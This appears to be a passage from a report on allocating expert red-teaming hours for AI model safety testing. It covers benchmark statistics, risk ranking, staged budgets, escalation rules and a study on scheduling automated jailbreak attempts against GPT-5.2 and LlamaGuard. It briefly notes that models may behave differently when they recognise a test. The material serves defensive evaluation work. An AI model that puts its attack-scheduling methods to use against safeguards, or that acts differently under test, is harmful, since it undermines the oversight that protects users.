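The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from unnecessary caution. Here, releasing the model with the weakness causes a loss 480 units greater than adding safeguards would have, and needless safeguards cause a loss of 20, so the ratio is 24. When a test produces no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 minus the detection probability, so a likelihood ratio of 0.375 corresponds to the same 62.5% detection probability as before.

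A benchmark, or fixed set of test prompts, often falls far short of this. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model with elevated risk gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If all 520 answers are harmless, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought elevated and acceptable risk were equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. The evidence is weak because the riskier model would also give 520 harmless answers 59% of the time.

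The number of clean prompts that would be enough depends on the two harm rates:

**Prompts needed = ln(required ratio) ÷ ln((1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate))**

In the table, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, as in Kaur. The row for the release example uses the same formula with the ratio of 0.375.

| What the clean result has to do | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
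|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Change the decision in the release example | 195 | 1,961 | 19,616 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The same 520 prompts are therefore plenty to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but nearly useless for one that occurs once in 10,000. Kaur argues that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks worthless, and the left-hand column supports this. A developer can test for common harms with software and cheap labour, and save its experts for rare ones.

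Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can shift the odds under a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, the preprint advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Nobody has established whether help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare.

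### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Skilled red-teamers can do much better than a benchmark, provided their methods work more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with two invented red-team campaigns. Both have a 90% attack success rate against an unsafe model, but one succeeds against an acceptable model 10% of the time and the other 85%.

| | Succeeds against acceptable models 10% of the time | Succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time |
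|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a failed campaign | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Chance of a weakness afterwards, from 10% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a successful campaign | 9 | 1.06 |

In the release example, one failed campaign of the first kind would change the decision. It provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. One failed campaign of the second kind would not change the decision, and a successful one would give the developer almost no information, because this attack works on nearly everything.

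The percentages are illustrative, but a team like AISI's, which has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, faces this problem. It needs a measure on which models differ, such as the expert time a jailbreak takes or how much harm the resulting answers would allow.

To measure how well a method distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones, a developer can try it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring how often the method succeeds against an acceptable model is harder, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case success against the reference model overstates what the method would find in the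 model being evaluated.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but often they aren't. Benchmark writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would carry roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts.

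Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so the 1,640 answers are not 1,640 independent trials. Readers also cannot work out what share of the answers was harmful, because the document counts prompts, not answers.

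For expert red-teaming, the assumption matters even more. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without seeing the first one's notes. But two people with the same training may miss the same weakness, so the second clean result usually adds less evidence than the formula implies.

Kaur admits that the mathematics is old. The harm rates are assumptions, so the exact numbers of prompts will be wrong for any particular model. The contrast between common and rare harms is much more reliable, because a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts.

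### A procedure for ranking cases

A planner can rank the cases by asking a few questions about each. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend that decision makers first narrow the options by intuition, then use formal analysis only where they think it will be worthwhile. An afternoon of rough estimates should be enough to drop many cases.

1. **Can anyone still act?** Name the decision, the person who will make it and the date. If the launch terms are fixed, or if the developer will restrict a feature whatever the testers find, the case gets no hours for the purpose of that decision.
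2. **How severe is the harm?** Estimate the loss if the developer goes ahead with the weakness, and the cost of the cautious option. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the decision threshold.
3. **How far is the case from the threshold?** Estimate the chance of a weakness from earlier models, automated tests or expert judgement. This shows what the developer would do without a test, and whether a finding or a clean result would change it.
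4. **Can these testers reduce the uncertainty?** Estimate the highest detection probability they could reach with unlimited time. If that is below the break-even point, they are the wrong team or it is the wrong test.
5. **How many hours would it take?** Work out the value for a realistic number of hours, subtract the costs, and divide by the hours.

The following invented cases show how this ranking can differ from a ranking by severity. Values are in the same units as before and exclude the cost of the experts' time.

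| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Advice in a mental health crisis | Voice feature with fixed launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe weakness | 30% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Loss if released with it | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of safeguards | 50 | 20 | 20 | Not possible in time |
| Decision threshold | 1% | 4% | 4% | None |
| Action without a test | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Release | Release |
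| Average hours to find the weakness | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Hours proposed | 280 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Value of the test | 29.5 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| **Value per 100 hours** | **10.5** | **20.5** | **31.1** | **0** |

Biological weapons would cause by far the largest loss, and the full 280-hour test for them has the highest total value. The first 187 hours of that test have no value unless more follow, so a developer that can get only 100 hours from biologists should add the safeguards and have the biologists test those. Testing the crisis advice has the highest value per hour because its weakness is easy to find and a finding would stop an unsafe release.

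The ranking works best within each kind of expertise. It depends on the hours proposed, so the planner should try two or three different numbers of hours for each case and keep the best.

Cases that affect the same decision should be evaluated together. Suppose a model might have two independent weaknesses, each with a 10% chance of being present and a loss of 500 if it is, and one set of safeguards costing 20 would prevent both harms. A perfect test for only one weakness has no value, because the other still leaves an expected loss of 50 if the developer releases without safeguards, which is more than the safeguards cost. A planner who scored the two tests separately would therefore reject both. Perfect tests for both weaknesses would find neither 81% of the time, and the developer would save 20 each time by releasing without safeguards, so the two tests together are worth 16.2.

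### When the probabilities are guesses

A 10% chance of a severe weakness is often a guess, and critics will say that calculating with it only makes it look scientific. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the starting guess can matter enormously when a test finds no failures. They describe three people who begin with very different beliefs about how often something fails. By their formulas, after 520 trials without a failure, one should expect a failure about once in 520 trials, another once in 52,000, and the third once in 6.8 million. If the trials had produced a fair number of both failures and successes, the three would nearly agree.

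A developer that splits its hours evenly, or gives them all to the risk in the news, is still judging where testing is useful, but without writing that judgement down. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that when each round of testing has a substantial fixed cost, the decision whether to test at all must depend on prior beliefs. They call stating those beliefs as accurately as possible a "vital and unavoidable responsibility of the decision maker".

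A planner can check which conclusions hold across a wide range of guesses. In the release example, the 115-hour test has some value for any starting chance of a weakness up to about 29%, so a planner who is unsure whether the chance is 5% or 20% can book it either way. The 44-hour test is worth about 9 units if the chance is 5% and nothing if it is 10%, so the decision to book it depends on which guess is right. It also helps to ask several experts for their estimates separately, before they discuss them, and to compare the estimates with the results afterwards.

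This ranking works less well for very rare and very severe harms. If plausible guesses at the probability range from one in a hundred to one in a million, the planner can get almost any ranking by choosing a different guess. The estimates are then useful mainly for showing that a clean test result won't rule out the harm, and the developer should choose its safeguards as if no test had taken place.

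### Keeping hours for risks nobody has listed

A ranking can include only the risks that someone has thought of. A weakness that isn't on the list has no estimated probability, so it gets no expert hours, however dangerous it is. The more strictly a developer follows the procedure, the less time experts have to look for unlisted weaknesses.

The remedy is to set aside some hours for open-ended search before ranking anything else. The release example suggests that the expected value of this search can justify the hours. Nobody adds safeguards against a weakness they haven't imagined, so a model with an unlisted weakness is released by default, and searching for one has value from the first hour. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an unlisted severe weakness that would cause a loss of 500 units, and testers would need 200 hours on average to find it. A 40-hour search has an 18% chance of finding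 the weakness if it exists, and is worth about 4.4 units. That is 11 units per 100 hours, slightly more than the biology test in the table.

These numbers are also guesses, and less reliable than the others, so they can't determine the right size for the reserve. Ten percent of the 400 hours seems a reasonable start. Those 40 hours are better given to one or two experienced people who choose their own targets than spread across the cases on the list. Their manager should protect the reserve in the last week before launch, when planned tests are running late and open-ended search looks like the easiest thing to cut. If the search keeps finding weaknesses that change decisions, the next exercise should have a bigger reserve.

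### When developers choose their own thresholds

The most serious objection is that a developer that wants to release its model can choose numbers that favour release. If it puts the loss at 150 units instead of 500, the threshold rises from 4% to 13%, and releasing a model with a 10% chance of a severe weakness becomes the recommended choice. Even an honest calculation will favour release if it counts only the company's own losses, because the public may suffer most of the harm while the company pays the full cost of a delay.

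The procedure can also excuse a developer from testing. A company that will launch regardless of what testers find can correctly say that the tests have no value for its decision. But the results might change what a regulator, customer or insurer decides, so the check for whether anyone can still act should include people outside the company. If a developer drops a severe risk from its test plan because no finding would alter its launch, it should say so publicly.

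Publishing thresholds before testing makes it harder to adjust them afterwards. Kaur recommends that, before deciding on deployment, developers register the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect, their sampling methods and their decision criteria. For the release example, a developer could publish the 4% threshold, the two costs behind it, and the detection probability that a clean result has to reach. Anyone could then see that a clean 44-hour test doesn't justify release.

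Outsiders usually have much less information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both counts, readers can't check a result against any threshold.

Publishing a threshold leaves a record if the company later changes it, but the company can still set a lenient one or announce a new one before its next model. For harms that fall mainly on the public, it would be better for someone other than the developer to estimate the loss. The developer knows more than outsiders about what safeguards and delays cost, so it could still supply those figures for an auditor to check.

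## Dividing a fixed budget across stages

Ranking the cases shows which risks deserve expert time, but the ranking changes as results come in. It is better to commit some hours in advance, because specialists may otherwise take other work, and to decide on the rest after the first tests, when the planner can use the results.

### The procedure

1. **List the decisions and their dates.** For each decision, work back to the last day on which a finding could still lead to a tested fix. Suppose the developer decides on launch at the end of week 12. If retesting takes two weeks, building a safeguard three and confirming a finding one, testers have to find the weakness by the end of week 6. A later finding can still delay or restrict the launch.
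2. **Set a minimum for each severe risk.** The guesses behind the ranking may be wrong, and a minimum limits the damage. Fifty hours per risk is just above the 49 at which a clean result began to matter in the release example.
3. **Run cheap screens on every risk.** Software tries known attacks, and experts look at the results that automated graders can't settle.
4. **Escalate by written rules.** Before testing starts, decide which results will send a risk to deeper probing and which will end the search.
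5. **Hold an interim review.** It should come when the screens are finished and engineers still have time to change the design.
6. **Protect the hours for confirmation, retesting and surprises.** Nobody should spend them on more probing, however promising it looks.

OpenAI combines screens and expert work in a similar way. When it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, OpenAI said it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore relies on a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up, alongside expert-led "deep dives".

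### A plan for 600 hours

Suppose the example developer raises its budget from 400 expert hours to 600 for the same three risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and advice in a mental health crisis.

| Step | Hours | What they pay for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 60 | Threat models, decision dates and thresholds | Weeks 1–2 |
| Tests and grading rules | 60 | Test requests, grading examples and a trial run | Weeks 1–2 |
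| Screening | 90 | 30 hours per risk on the training checkpoint | Week 3 |
| Deep probing | 210 | 70 hours per risk on the near-final model | Weeks 4–6 |
| Confirmation | 60 | 15 findings at four hours each | Weeks 3–7 |
| Retesting | 60 | 20 hours per risk, with the final safeguards | Weeks 11–12 |
| Reserve | 60 | 40 hours of open-ended search and 20 for problems after release | Weeks 4–6 and after launch |

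Screening and deep probing take 300 hours, or half the budget. Each risk gets at least 50 hours, with 30 for screening and 20 for deep probing. The developer can move the remaining 150 hours of deep probing at the interim review.

The split is a starting point. A developer that already has good tests from an earlier model might move 30 of the 60 hours for building tests to probing. One that expects many findings would need more time to confirm them.

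The planner also has to check that the experts can work enough hours in the weeks when they are needed. Seventy hours over three weeks is about 23 hours a week. If each biologist can spare five hours a week, the developer needs five biologists, and all of them must have access by the start of week 4.

### Rules for escalating and stopping

Tencent's Zhuque Lab has published an open-source framework with explicit rules for spending a testing budget. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe how part of it tests AI agents, which can use tools such as web browsers and databases. The tester is also a language model and can reach the agent only through conversation. Every exchange costs money and counts towards the limit on requests, so the tester follows four rules:

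- **Check for the capability first.** If the agent can't retrieve documents, for example, nobody can attack it through a retrieved document. The tester sends at most one light probe and moves on.
- **Start with the simplest request.** The tester tries disguised requests, and then open attempts to break the safeguards, only if the agent refuses the simpler ones.
- **Stop at the first confirmed case.** Once the tester has confirmed one weakness of a given type, it stops looking for that type.
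- **Count the exchanges.** The report gives the total number as the cost of the test.

The framework applies the same idea to the choice of method, using the one that needs the fewest resources among those that can provide the kind of evidence the question requires. A fixed rule is enough to identify outdated software, while measuring how often attacks on a model succeed takes many trials. If a method can't produce the right kind of evidence, running it for longer won't help.

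Some findings also take much less expert time to confirm than others. To test whether an agent will fetch a forbidden web address, the tester uses a page that contains a known code word. If the word appears in the agent's answer, confirming the finding takes little expert judgement. Whether an agent has shown someone data they had no right to see depends on who that person is and what the agent's owner allows. Experts should spend their confirmation time mainly on cases like this.

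Yang and colleagues don't measure how much the rules save, and the rules can miss weaknesses. An agent may have a tool that it doesn't mention in conversation, so one light probe can miss a real risk. Stopping at the first case leaves other weaknesses undiscovered, and if a simple request works, the tester never learns whether harder attacks would work. An organiser who uses these rules should therefore start the search again once a fix is in place.

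For expert red-teaming, the rules could look like this:

| Result of the screen | What happens next |
|---|---|
| An expert confirms a severe weakness | Stop looking for more proof, and use the hours to design and test a fix |
| No severe weakness, and its estimated chance is between a third of the decision threshold and three times the threshold | Add deep probing beyond the minimum |
| No severe weakness, and its estimated chance is below a third of the threshold | Do only the minimum |
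| No severe weakness, but its estimated chance is above three times the threshold | Add safeguards, and use the hours to attack them |
| The model lacks the capability | Check briefly, and again with each new version |

The factor of three is arbitrary, but it's important to choose it before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes a finding can decide afterwards that it didn't meet the standard for more testing.

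### Scheduling automated attempts

Software can make much finer adjustments than a planner because it receives the result of each attempt almost immediately. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests how best to choose from a fixed library of 30 attacks when the software has up to five attempts per harmful request and stops at the first success.

The study compares four ways of ordering the attacks. The simplest uses success rates measured on 50 other requests. The second also asks a language model which attacks suit the request and the target.

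The third, Thompson sampling, updates the past rates as results arrive. For each attack it keeps a range of plausible success rates, which a Beta distribution describes with two numbers:

**α = 5 × past success rate + 1 + new successes**

**β = 5 × (1 − past success rate) + 1 + new failures**

The average of the range is α ÷ (α + β). An attack that used to work 80% of the time starts with α = 5 and β = 2, for an average of 71%. After three failures, β is 5 and the average is 50%. For each request, the software draws a random rate from every attack's range and tries the attacks in order, highest first. Attacks with few trials have wide ranges, so their draws are sometimes the highest and the software tries them first.

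The fourth method combines the language model's ranking with results from earlier requests. It adjusts slowly, so an attack that has failed twenty times and never succeeded drops only about three places out of 30.

The researchers tried all four on three models, and tested the hardest to break, GPT-5.2, with three added defences. The table shows how often they broke GPT-5.2 within five attempts. LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, changed the results more than the other defences.

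| How the software orders the attacks | No added defence | LlamaGuard | No added defence or past rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77% | 19% | 19% (random order) |
| Past rates and a language model's advice | 79% | 28% | 55% |
| Past rates and new results (Thompson sampling) | 78% | 25% | 64% |
| All three | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Without an added defence, good past rates leave little room for improvement. When LlamaGuard was added, the top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. The combined method adapted better than the others but still failed on about two-thirds of requests.

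The main benefit of the combined method is more successful attacks from the same number of attempts. It doesn't clearly save computing. On GPT-5.2 without an added defence, it cut the text processed in attacks by about 1,100 tokens per request, but asking the language model for advice took almost 11,900. About 90% of those came from a cache and so take less computing, but the other 1,200 alone slightly exceed the saving.

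The study allocates automated attempts rather than experts' time. An attempt takes little time and gives a clear yes or no, whereas a virologist may work for a week without reaching a clear result. The example developer has three risks and perhaps a dozen findings, which is far too few to guide a method like Thompson sampling. The software is also rewarded for any success, so it favours attacks that already work, while an organiser wants experts to find unknown weaknesses.

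*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* is therefore most useful for the screening step. It also suggests that planners should re-rank attacks whenever the safeguards change.

### The interim review

By the end of week 3, the developer has spent 210 hours. The screen for biological weapons has revealed a severe weakness, which experts have confirmed. The screens for cyberattacks and crisis advice have revealed nothing severe.

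In the previous section, the cyber risk began with a 5% chance of a severe weakness that testers would find once every 50 hours on average. Crisis advice began with a 3% chance of one that they would find once every 20 hours. If screening finds weaknesses at those rates, 30 clean hours lower the chance to 2.8% for cyber, which is still near the 4% threshold, and to 0.7% for crisis advice, which is far below it.

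| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Crisis advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the review | Failed | Near the threshold | Far below the threshold | |
| Deep probing, planned | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| Deep probing, revised | 20 | 120 | 20 | 160 |
| Retesting, planned | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Retesting, revised | 70 | 20 | 20 | 110 |

For biological weapons, the developer will now add safeguards whatever else the experts find. The experts still spend 20 hours on deep probing, because engineers designing the fix need to know how far the weakness extends. The other 50 hours move to retesting, which increases from the planned 20 hours to 70. If the safeguards have a gap that testers would find once every 50 hours on average, the extra time raises the chance of finding it from 33% to 75%.

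This change uses the same biologists but moves their hours from weeks 4–6 to weeks 11–12. The developer has to ask them in advance to keep both periods free, and should not let them continue their search just because the search is going well.

The other 50 hours move from crisis advice to cyberattacks. Based on the losses and safeguard costs in the previous section, the extra hours on cyberattacks would save an expected $21,000, while the hours cut from crisis advice would have saved $11,000. At the rates used earlier, 50 hours of a psychiatrist's time cost $15,000, which is more than the expected saving, while 50 hours of a security engineer's time cost $6,500.

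A psychiatrist can't look for security flaws, so this move requires cancelling some of the psychiatrist's hours and booking more of the security engineer's, which the contracts must allow. The developer could guarantee each specialist the minimum hours and pay a small fee for the option of more. Without such an agreement, it would owe the psychiatrist for the cancelled hours, and the security engineer might be unavailable.

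The budget still totals 600 hours, and the hours for confirmation and the reserve are unchanged. If a review moves no hours between stages, the original plan may have been right, or people may have been unwilling to change it, which is worth checking.

### Early and late testing

Early tests can still change the design. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. This evidence, the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in OpenAI's research made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. A test in launch week would have come too late to prompt this, because most of the training would have been over.

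Late tests measure the system that people will use. They can also be easier to arrange because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, a model without safeguards may not exist unless engineers prepare one. The budget for early testing has to include the engineers' time.

Experts should examine the model's abilities early and leave most attacks on the safeguards until the safeguards are nearly finished. A severe finding on an early version is good reason to act, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety because the model may become more capable with more training.

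OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) mentions that testers may work on several versions of a model during one exercise. With a fixed budget, each additional version leaves fewer hours for the others, so a planner should add one only if testing it could change a decision.

### When evidence carries over

Some of what experts learn from one version still applies to the next. A finding usually remains relevant until someone shows the weakness is gone, but a clean result stays valid only if nothing has changed that could have created or exposed a weakness.

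| What has changed | Old findings | Old clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | Rerun the attacks and try variations | Keep results about the model's abilities; repeat tests of the safeguards |
| More training | Rerun the attacks | Repeat wherever the model may have become more able or more willing to help |
| New tools or internet access | Keep, but judge the severity again | Repeat for any harm that the new access makes easier |
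| Nothing, but time has passed | Keep | Keep, but try attacks that have appeared since |

Test requests and grading rules usually stay valid longer than results do. If the threat model has not changed, experts can reuse most of the requests and rules and save some of the 60 hours.

A planner can also estimate how far a clean result from an earlier checkpoint still applies to a later model. In the 600-hour example, the review treated the checkpoint's clean cyber result as fully valid for the near-final model. If there is a 2% chance that later training added a new weakness, the total chance of a weakness rises from 2.8% to about 4.8%. That is above the threshold, so the developer can no longer skip the safeguards based on the screen alone. If 120 hours of testing on the near-final model found no weakness, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, assuming a new weakness is as easy to find as an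 old one.

The EU's code of practice also lets a developer reuse some evidence by exempting models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one from external testing. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. The exemption saves expert time when a new version differs only slightly, but benchmarks detect rare weaknesses poorly and may also miss changes outside the model. In the scheduling study, adding LlamaGuard changed the ranking of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.2, even though the model itself stayed the same.

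Before relying on test results from an earlier version of a model, the developer can have a few experts spend some hours testing both versions. They should try the attacks that came closest to succeeding on the earlier version, since a small change is most likely to make those work. If the new version behaves differently, the developer should repeat the earlier tests that found no problems.

### Evidence that arrives after newer models

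Some important questions take longer to answer than the time between model releases. One is whether AI can help a novice do dangerous work in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

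The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and at getting through the early steps of most tasks, so the models probably gave some help.

This is weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the actual rates were much lower, which left too few successes to compare. They estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who thought that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and who knew only that the difference wasn't significant, should lower the probability they give to a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

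METR (2026), where one of the trial's senior authors works, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on it for more than a year. At 1,500 project hours a year each, they spent more than 6,000 hours, ten times the example developer's budget. The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, but they were novices, so these do not count as expert hours.

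Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. Its references include documents for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out after the trial ended.

A developer can't wait for such a trial before each launch. METR proposes running one about twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmarks that companies run on every model. This makes sense because most of a trial's cost is fixed, and adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there. But this schedule suits only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it hosts. A company can't take back published weights when a worrying result arrives months later.

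The faster tests are worth checking because they can give a different impression of how much AI helps. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both an internet-only group and experts on biology tasks done on a computer. These tasks tested knowledge and problem-solving without any laboratory work, so the two results don't contradict each other. A planner with only the computer-based result might overestimate how much AI helps in the laboratory.

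Late evidence can also improve the estimates that go into the next plan. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also thought that a future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI would correspond to only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, even a result that large would change a decision only when the estimated risk is already within a factor of two of the threshold.

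The trial also shows why escalation rules need a test run. Participants had to pass a pipetting task before starting the main ones, and so few passed at first that the organisers relaxed the standard on the second day. They also let people move on after ten days of trying. Without these changes, many participants might have been stuck on the preliminary task for most of the eight weeks. A developer can avoid similar trouble by using a few of its 60 test-building hours to try the tests and rules on an older model.

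### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No hours for retesting | Experts' contracts end before engineers finish the fixes; engineers close findings after rerunning only the original prompts | Book retesting dates in the first contract |
| Experts idle while the developer arranges access | Timesheets show paid hours, but the logs show no queries | Have one tester complete a trial run before the others start |
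| Screening uses up the budget | Screening passes 90 hours before the review; experts read routine outputs; unconfirmed results pile up | Cap the hours and have experts read a sample |
| Reports come too late | The report is due after the last day for a fix; testers save severe findings for the final draft | Report each severe finding as soon as an expert confirms it |

Delays in access can use up a large share of the budget. Suppose five specialists each set aside 14 hours for the first week of deep probing but can't log in until the week is over. If the developer has to pay them anyway, it loses 70 hours, a third of its planned deep probing. Starting a week later might save those hours, but it would leave testers only two weeks to find weaknesses early enough for the developer to fix them and test the fixes.
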